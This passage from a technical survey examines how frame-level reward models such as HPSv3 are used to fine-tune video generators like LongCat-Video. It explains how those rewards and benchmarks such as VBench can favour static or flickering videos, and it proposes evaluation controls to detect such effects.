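Later Seedance reports contain less about training. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) mentions rewards for motion, aesthetics and sound without describing the models behind them. It also observes that several leading video models generate slow motion, which makes their videos look more stable but less lively. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) covers the model's abilities and evaluation but not its rewards.

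### LongCat-Video's four rewards

The food-delivery company Meituan gives far more detail about LongCat-Video, which has 13.6 billion parameters. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, its developers used GRPO with four rewards of equal weight:

- HPSv3-general is the mean HPSv3 score of all frames, with "A high-quality image" as the prompt for every video.
- HPSv3-percentile uses the video's caption as the prompt and averages only the top 30% of frame scores, or about 28 of 93 frames.
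- The motion reward comes from a version of VideoAlign that the developers fine-tuned on their own labelled videos, in greyscale.
- The text reward comes from another fine-tuned version of VideoAlign, which receives colour videos.

The percentile version allows for captions that describe a sequence of events. If a man opens a door and a dog runs out, the frames before the dog appears match the caption poorly. A plain mean would penalise the video for these frames, but the top 30% of frames can come from the part where the man and the dog are both visible.

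Greyscale keeps the motion reward from favouring particular colours, the kind of bias described earlier for image scorers. The developers also found that the scorer's validation loss began to rise later than with colour videos, a sign of less overfitting. The two HPSv3 rewards still depend on colour, so greyscale prevents colour bias only in the motion reward.

One GRPO update works as follows:

1. Take 64 prompts and generate four videos for each, starting all four from the same noise.
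2. Add fresh noise at a single step, chosen at random from the first six of 16, and keep all other steps deterministic. The differences between the four videos then come entirely from that step.
3. Score each finished video with the four rewards.
4. For each reward, subtract the mean of the four videos and divide by a measure of spread.
5. Add up the four results to get the video's advantage, then make the noisy step of high-scoring videos more likely and that of low-scoring ones less likely. A small penalty discourages departures from the original model.

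Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences. If four videos have HPSv3 scores of 8.00, 8.02, 8.04 and 8.06, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the best one gets an advantage of 1.34. LongCat-Video divides instead by the largest standard deviation among all groups in the batch. If that is 1, the advantage shrinks to 0.03. This keeps small scorer errors from steering the update, but it does not help if videos with less motion score higher by a wide margin.

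### One number for the whole clip

With backpropagation, every pixel of a scored frame gets its own correction. Under GRPO, each HPSv3 reward supplies one number for the whole clip, and the direction of the update comes from the random noise. If $\epsilon$ is the noise added at the chosen step, $\hat A$ the advantage and $v_\theta$ the network's prediction, the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* derives a contribution from each video of

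$$-\frac{3}{2}\,\hat A\;\epsilon\cdot\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta}$$

The network learns to move the latent in the direction of $\epsilon$ without the added noise if the video scored above its group's average, and in the opposite direction if it scored below.

For a 93-frame clip of 832 by 480 pixels, $\epsilon$ has about 2.4 million values, most of which have little to do with the score. One group of four videos is therefore a very rough guide. Over many videos the irrelevant parts tend to cancel, because for normally distributed noise of strength $s$ around a latent $\mu$,

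$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\mu+s\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]=s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R(\mu+s\epsilon)\big]$$

On average, the score-weighted noise points along the gradient of the reward. The developers also describe GRPO as estimating this gradient by random search. GRPO therefore doesn't remove the scorer's biases or its insensitivity to frame order. It probably makes faint pixel patterns that wrongly raise the score harder to find, since four random samples seldom reveal them.

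The timing of the noise also matters because layout and broad motion form at high noise levels. LongCat-Video's schedule has a time shift of 12, which under the usual formula places the first six steps at noise levels between 0.96 and 1, where 1 is pure noise. The four videos can therefore differ in how much they move. If the stillest one has the sharpest frames, its HPSv3 rewards reinforce stillness at the steps that determine motion.

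### Stillness under HPSv3

LongCat-Video reports that a frame score was exploited when used alone. In a figure on training with single rewards, the paper attributes a "static tendency" to hacking of HPSv3, and says the motion reward counteracts it while HPSv3 still improves the picture. The evidence is a set of sample frames, with no measurement of motion and no account of how long the model trained.

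As in the earlier four-frame example, freezing a clip on its best frame raises a plain mean such as HPSv3-general. It also raises HPSv3-percentile, but by less. If a moving clip's frame scores are spread evenly from 6 to 10, freezing it on the best frame adds 2 to the mean and 0.6 to the average of the top 30%.

HPSv3 supplies two of the four equally weighted rewards, which together can outweigh the motion reward. For example, a still clip with an advantage of +1 on both HPSv3 rewards, −1 on motion and 0 on text has a total of +1, so training would reinforce it. To cancel the two frame rewards, the motion reward has to penalise stillness about twice as strongly as each of them favours it. *GraftOOD* also casts doubt on the motion reward, since its VideoAlign motion score did not prevent a loss of motion. LongCat-Video's retrained version of the score may work better, but the developers do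 not report dynamic degree with and without it.

Human ratings of the finished LongCat-Video model don't show how the frame rewards affected motion. In image-to-video tests against three other systems, it scored highest for visual quality (3.27 out of 5) and lowest for motion quality (3.59), as would be expected if the frame rewards had outweighed the motion reward. But GRPO training used only text-to-video prompts, and in text-to-video comparisons people preferred LongCat-Video's motion to Wan2.2's. Without ratings from before GRPO, neither result can be attributed to the rewards.

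### Reward mixtures in 2026

Other developers have since followed LongCat-Video in using HPSv3. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) uses LongCat-Video's four-reward recipe with equal weights. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also applies HPSv3 to all frames, as one of six reward models. Three of the others score the amount of motion, its coherence and the consistency of human movement.

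Choi and colleagues replaced VideoAlign's visual quality score with the two HPSv3 rewards and kept its motion and text scores. They also added a motion reward that compares optical flow with a threshold that grows with resolution and is about 11 pixels for a video 480 pixels high. *Stream4D* (2026) combines HPSv2 with a motion reward and a reward for frames that fit a reconstructed three-dimensional scene. Its motion reward multiplies terms for the amount of movement, smoothness and rigidity, so a smooth clip with almost no movement scores low.

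The weights vary widely, as the table shows. *Stream4D* has three rows because it uses different weights for each of the generators it trains.

| Training mixture | Frame scorer | Motion | Other | Frame scorer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongCat-Video Technical Report* | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 6% |
| *Stream4D*, Self-Forcing | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13% |
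| *Stream4D*, Causal-Forcing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 29% |
| *Stream4D*, LongLive | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 25% |

HPSv3's 6% share probably understates its influence in the mixture. Its scores span a wider range than VideoAlign's, so if Choi and colleagues add the raw scores, the small weight partly just offsets the difference in scale. *Stream4D* first rescales each reward to the same mean and spread, which makes its weights easier to compare. On Causal-Forcing, it gives the frame scorer slightly more weight than the motion reward.

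These mixtures resemble T2V-Turbo's earlier combination of an image and a video reward, but most now include a reward specifically for motion. This suggests that developers trust frame scorers to judge how a video looks but not how it moves. LongCat-Video's developers come close to saying so. For the others, another possible reason is that a generator may produce nearly static videos even before reward training. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* describes static, image-like clips as a general tendency of text-to-video models and does not attribute them to HPSv3.

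Adding a motion reward also leaves developers with a trade-off. In the method *GraftOOD* proposes, the settings that increased motion also lowered HPSv3 scores. Some of that drop may come from ordinary motion blur, which developers who want lively videos have to accept.

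## What human raters and benchmarks register

Developers mostly judge a tuned video model by showing people pairs of videos and counting votes, or by running VBench. In the early studies of frame rewards, the tuned models did better on both measures. But a model can win the vote or raise its VBench total even if its videos flicker more or move less than they did before tuning.

### Votes between pairs of videos

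Yuan and colleagues recruited two people with research experience in generative models to compare videos from InstructVideo and the untuned ModelScopeT2V for 100 prompts, 80 of them about animals. The raters preferred InstructVideo on quality in 75.5% of comparisons and ModelScopeT2V in 9.0%, and rated the rest as ties. On fit to the prompt, they rated 57% of comparisons as ties.

The quality question covered general visual quality, pleasing texture and detail, and how smoothly structure and colour changed over time. Raters were therefore told to watch for twitching and colour jitter, but they gave a single answer for all these criteria. The model they judged also used the centre weights that Yuan and colleagues had added to suppress jitter. Nobody rated the version with a plain mean, so the study doesn't show whether these raters would have marked it down.

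Prabhudesai and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare ModelScope with a version tuned with VADER on HPS, collecting 100 responses to each of two questions. Workers preferred the VADER version by 79% to 21% on video quality and by 61% to 39% on fit to the prompt. If the responses were independent, the margins of error are about 8 and 10 points, so both leads are statistically significant, though the lead on prompt fit only barely. The study did not include a separate question about motion.

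The T2V-Turbo study was larger, with 700 prompts. Li and colleagues asked crowd workers which video was more visually appealing, which fitted the text better and which they preferred. The workers favoured T2V-Turbo over its teachers and the students distilled without rewards. They did not rate the student trained on the image reward alone, so the effects of the two rewards can't be separated using their votes. Again, no question mentioned motion. The clips had only 16 frames, which is one or two seconds at the frame rates used in training, and a worker needed about 30 seconds for each task. Workers could notice a garish picture in that time, but could more easily miss a slight shimmer.

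### One answer for picture and motion

A single vote adds up everything the rater notices. Suppose that better frames add $q$ to a video's appeal, that extra flicker subtracts $f$, and that people choose according to the formula used to train the image scorers:

$$P(\text{tuned video preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q-f)}}$$

VADER's 79% of the vote on overall quality corresponds to $q-f=1.33$. The frames could have improved by 1.33 with no change in flicker, or by 2.33 with increased flicker subtracting 1. In the second case, only 27% of raters would have chosen VADER's video if asked about steadiness alone.

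The untuned models in these studies produced dull, soft frames, so $q$ could increase a lot. A modern generator's frames are already good, so the same amount of flicker would be more likely to determine which video raters prefer.

VisionReward (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a video reward that adds up a vision-language model's answers to 64 yes-or-no questions, such as whether movement is smooth, using learned weights. In the paper's 5,270 pairs of generated videos, the video with the higher total score was worse on at least one of nine dimensions in 1,456 pairs, or 28%.

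Xu and colleagues used such pairs to train the video model CogVideoX to produce more videos like the winners. By VisionReward's own measure, the overall score rose from 4.303 to 4.515, but the movement score fell from 0.053 to 0.034. When they used only pairs whose winner was at least as good as the loser on every dimension, the movement score fell less, to 0.042, and the overall score rose further, to 4.573.

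Separate questions can reveal what an overall vote hides, as the question about motion did in Ding and colleagues' study of DOLLAR.

Simple questions about one video at a time may also produce more reliable labels than comparisons. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labeled the same material in two ways. They agreed 77% of the time when passing or failing single videos and 55% when comparing pairs. These raw figures exaggerate the difference, because guessing produces more agreement when there are fewer possible answers. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs. The labels concerned deformed subjects, implausible physics and fit to the prompt, so the advantage might not carry over to flicker.

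### What VBench's total rewards

VBench scores motion and flicker separately, which should make it better than a single vote. But many papers lead with its total score, and a large part of that total comes from two image scorers averaged over the frames, the LAION predictor for aesthetic quality and MUSIQ for image quality. *VBench++* (2024), the extended version of the benchmark, calls aesthetic and image quality "frame-wise quality".

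Li and colleagues give the weights. In the quality score, dynamic degree counts half and the other six dimensions count fully, for a sum of 6.5. The quality score then makes up four fifths of the total:

$$\text{Total}=\frac{4\times\text{Quality}+\text{Semantic}}{5}$$

The two frame scorers therefore account for $\frac{2}{6.5}\times\frac{4}{5}$, or about 25% of the total. Temporal flickering and motion smoothness together account for another 25%, and subject and background consistency together account for another 25%. Dynamic degree accounts for 6%.

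Some training rewards overlap with VBench. When VADER trains on the LAION predictor, its reward is the same as VBench's aesthetic quality score, apart from rescaling. HPSv2.1 overlaps less directly, in that it and VBench both use CLIP.

VBench's rescaling makes a raw point of steadiness count for more than a raw point of frame quality. The scale runs from 62.93 to 100 for temporal flickering and from 70.60 to 99.75 for smoothness, while aesthetic and image quality use the full range from 0 to 100. Losing one point on flickering therefore cancels a gain of 2.7 points on aesthetic quality, and losing one on smoothness cancels a gain of 3.4. Large gains in frame quality can still outweigh a loss of steadiness.

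The table uses these weights to compare two students that T2V-Turbo distilled from VideoCrafter2, one with only the image reward and one with no reward.

| Part of VBench | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic and image quality | +3.53 |
| Temporal flickering and motion smoothness | −1.17 |
| Subject and background consistency | +0.57 |
| Dynamic degree | +0.31 |
| Semantic score | +3.21 |
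| Total (from 73.97 to 80.42) | +6.45 |

Compared with the unrewarded student, the rewarded student gained three times as much from the frame scorers as it lost from reduced steadiness. Much of that gain reflected a real improvement, because the unrewarded student's videos were blurry. Compared with VideoCrafter2, the rewarded student lost 0.49 points for steadiness but gained 0.70 for image quality, and the two models' totals differed by only 0.02.

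Losing motion also lowers a model's score only slightly. If a developer froze every video from VideoCrafter2 on a frame of average quality, dynamic degree would fall from 42.5 to zero and lower the total by 2.6 points. But the scores for flickering, smoothness and consistency would all become nearly perfect and add about 2.1 points. Choosing frames with an image quality score four points above average would make up the remaining half point. The semantic score would probably fall too, because it includes a test for human actions, but most of its dimensions concern objects, colours and scenes that a still picture can show.

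*VBench* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that its scores closely match human judgements on every dimension. That comparison used four ordinary text-to-video models, none of them tuned on an image scorer. The LAION predictor may rank such models as people do and still overrate a model trained to produce the features that raise its score.

### Flicker and real movement

With $D$ as the average pixel change between neighbouring frames, in brightness levels, the flickering score is

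$$S=100\left(1-\frac{D}{255}\right)$$

The formula counts every change, whatever its cause. A smooth pan across a textured wall that changes each pixel by 15 levels per frame on average scores 94.1, even though it looks fine. A shot from a still camera in which the whole picture pulses by 5 levels scores higher, at 98.0, and a frozen clip scores 100.

The supplement to *VBench* (2024) describes a flickering test that uses prompts for static scenes and an optical-flow filter to remove any video that moves anyway. Its example of mild flicker scores 99.68 and its example of serious flicker scores 96.01. These scores correspond to average changes between frames of about 1 and 10 brightness levels, so a small difference in score can reflect a visible difference in flicker.

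Li and colleagues write that they carefully followed VBench's protocols when evaluating T2V-Turbo. If they also applied the filter, their flickering scores come from nearly static scenes, so livelier motion can't explain why the image reward lowered those scores. Blur could still explain the drop, as the earlier section described.

However, the filter prevents the test from detecting texture that shimmers only when something moves, such as the fur of a walking dog. The designers checked whether people rank models differently for flicker when the videos contain more motion, and found correlations of about 0.99 between three levels of motion. But each correlation uses the same four models, and fine-tuning with a scorer that rewards sharp fur could cause a problem those models didn't have.

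*Orbia* (2026), a benchmark for whether generated videos show a consistent three-dimensional world, applies the formula to only every second frame of a 16-frame-per-second video. If brightness alternates between 100 and 104 from frame to frame, the sampled frames are all equally bright and the clip gets a perfect flickering score. Orbia's smoothness measure would still detect the alternation, because it predicts a frame from its immediate neighbours and compares the prediction with the real frame.

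VBench includes dynamic degree because models that produced static videos had an unfair advantage on its other temporal measures. Dynamic degree averages the strongest 5% of the estimated motion between each pair of frames, so that small moving objects count, and then uses a threshold to class the video as moving or still. A model's score stays the same if all its videos slow down by half but remain above the threshold.

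### Agreement with human choices

Frame scorers' missing term for time would matter less in practice if they predicted people's choices between videos well. Xu and colleagues tested the scorers' predictions on two sets of human comparisons. GenAI-Bench has clips of up to two seconds, and MonetBench, their own set, has six-second clips. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer chose the same video as people did, excluding pairs that people called ties.

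| Scorer | Type | Two-second clips | Six-second clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Image | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | Image | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| ImageReward | Image | 72.1 | 58.4 |
| MPS | Image | 67.6 | 58.9 |
| VideoScore | Video | 71.4 | 54.9 |
| VisionReward | Video | 74.4 | 72.1 |

On the short clips, PickScore did slightly better than either video reward. On the longer ones, the best image scorer was 12.5 points above chance, while VisionReward was 22.1 points above. Xu and colleagues conclude that movement in longer videos is hard for reward models to judge.

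The two sets differ in more than length. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* notes that GenAI-Bench's clips differ greatly in quality and motion from the paper's own, newer videos. Older generators often produced obviously broken frames, and an image scorer can pick the less broken video without measuring motion. VisionReward also had an advantage on MonetBench because the benchmark's videos come from the same three generators as VisionReward's training videos. VideoScore, the other video reward, did worse there than every image scorer.

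A third set of comparisons, VideoGen-RewardBench, separates people's judgements of visual quality from their judgements of fit to the text. *VideoScore2* (2025) tested ImageReward on it, averaging scores over sampled frames. With ties excluded, ImageReward agreed with people on 58.6% of overall preferences and 60.7% of judgements about fit to the text. It agreed on only 51.4% of judgements about visual quality, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although visual quality is what frame scorers should judge best. ImageReward may put more weight on the prompt than other scorers do, so this result doesn't necessarily hold for HPSv2 or PickScore.

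A scorer that agrees well with human raters may still be unsafe to train on. Suppose that in 80% of pairs the video with better frames also has better motion, because stronger generators do both well. A scorer that sees only frames would then choose the video with better motion 80% of the time. Training on that scorer improves the frames but need not improve the motion, so the correlation between the two can disappear.

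IsoVRBench, the benchmark with rearranged clips, shows that ordinary comparisons are a poor measure of sensitivity to time. Li and colleagues found that VideoReward, the best reward model on rearranged clips, ranked third, seventh and last on three benchmarks that compare separately generated videos. Tests of general video understanding were no better at predicting this sensitivity. Two versions of VideoScore performed below chance on both of the tests examined, yet in cases where they preferred one clip, they ranked second and third among the reward models at recognising the original order.

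### A test that would catch the damage

A better test would train the same base model with and without the frame reward, using several random seeds for each. Developers would then compare checkpoints with similar image quality, so that neither version looks steadier merely because it is blurrier. Both versions would generate videos from the same new prompts, some for static scenes and some for fast action.

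The scorers that check the frames should differ from the one used in training. Replacing HPSv2 with PickScore or the LAION predictor is a weak check because all three build on CLIP. HPSv3 or a general vision-language model would be more independent, though either could also give higher scores to vivid colour.

Each measure of motion or overall video quality also needs a control with rearranged frames. If $M$ is the measure, and a prime marks the same videos with their segments in a different order, developers can calculate

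$$\Delta=\big[M(\text{tuned})-M(\text{tuned}')\big]-\big[M(\text{base})-M(\text{base}')\big]$$

If $M$ is an average of frame scores, both brackets are zero. If $M$ rises after tuning but $\Delta$ stays near zero, the gain probably comes from how the individual frames look. If tuning has frozen the videos, the first bracket is zero and $\Delta$ is negative, provided that $M$ scored the base model's videos higher in their original order. Moving whole segments is a stricter control than shuffling every frame, because shuffling produces flashing that even a crude measure can detect.

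Shuffling, used as a control, should impair only judgements about time. In *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons*, shuffling affected judgements about a video's content less than judgements about the order of events. A measure that fails on both may be unable to handle unusual input.

Flicker and motion belong side by side in the results. For static scenes, VBench's formula is adequate. For moving ones, developers can estimate where each pixel goes and compare it with the pixel at its new position:

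$$E=\text{mean}_p\,\big|x^{i+1}(p+u(p))-x^i(p)\big|$$

Here $u(p)$ is the estimated movement of pixel $p$ between frames $i$ and $i+1$. $E$ stays low when a car drives steadily across the picture but rises when the car's paint pulses. The estimate fails where one object uncovers another, and shimmering texture can be mistaken for movement, as happened when Ding and colleagues rewarded dynamic degree, so people still have to watch some of the videos.

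Raters could watch one video at a time and answer yes or no to whether it flickers, whether anything changes shape, and whether the requested movement happens. A study needs about 200 videos per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in visible flicker from 10% to 20% of videos. T2V-Turbo's study had 700 prompts, so it was large enough to include such a question.
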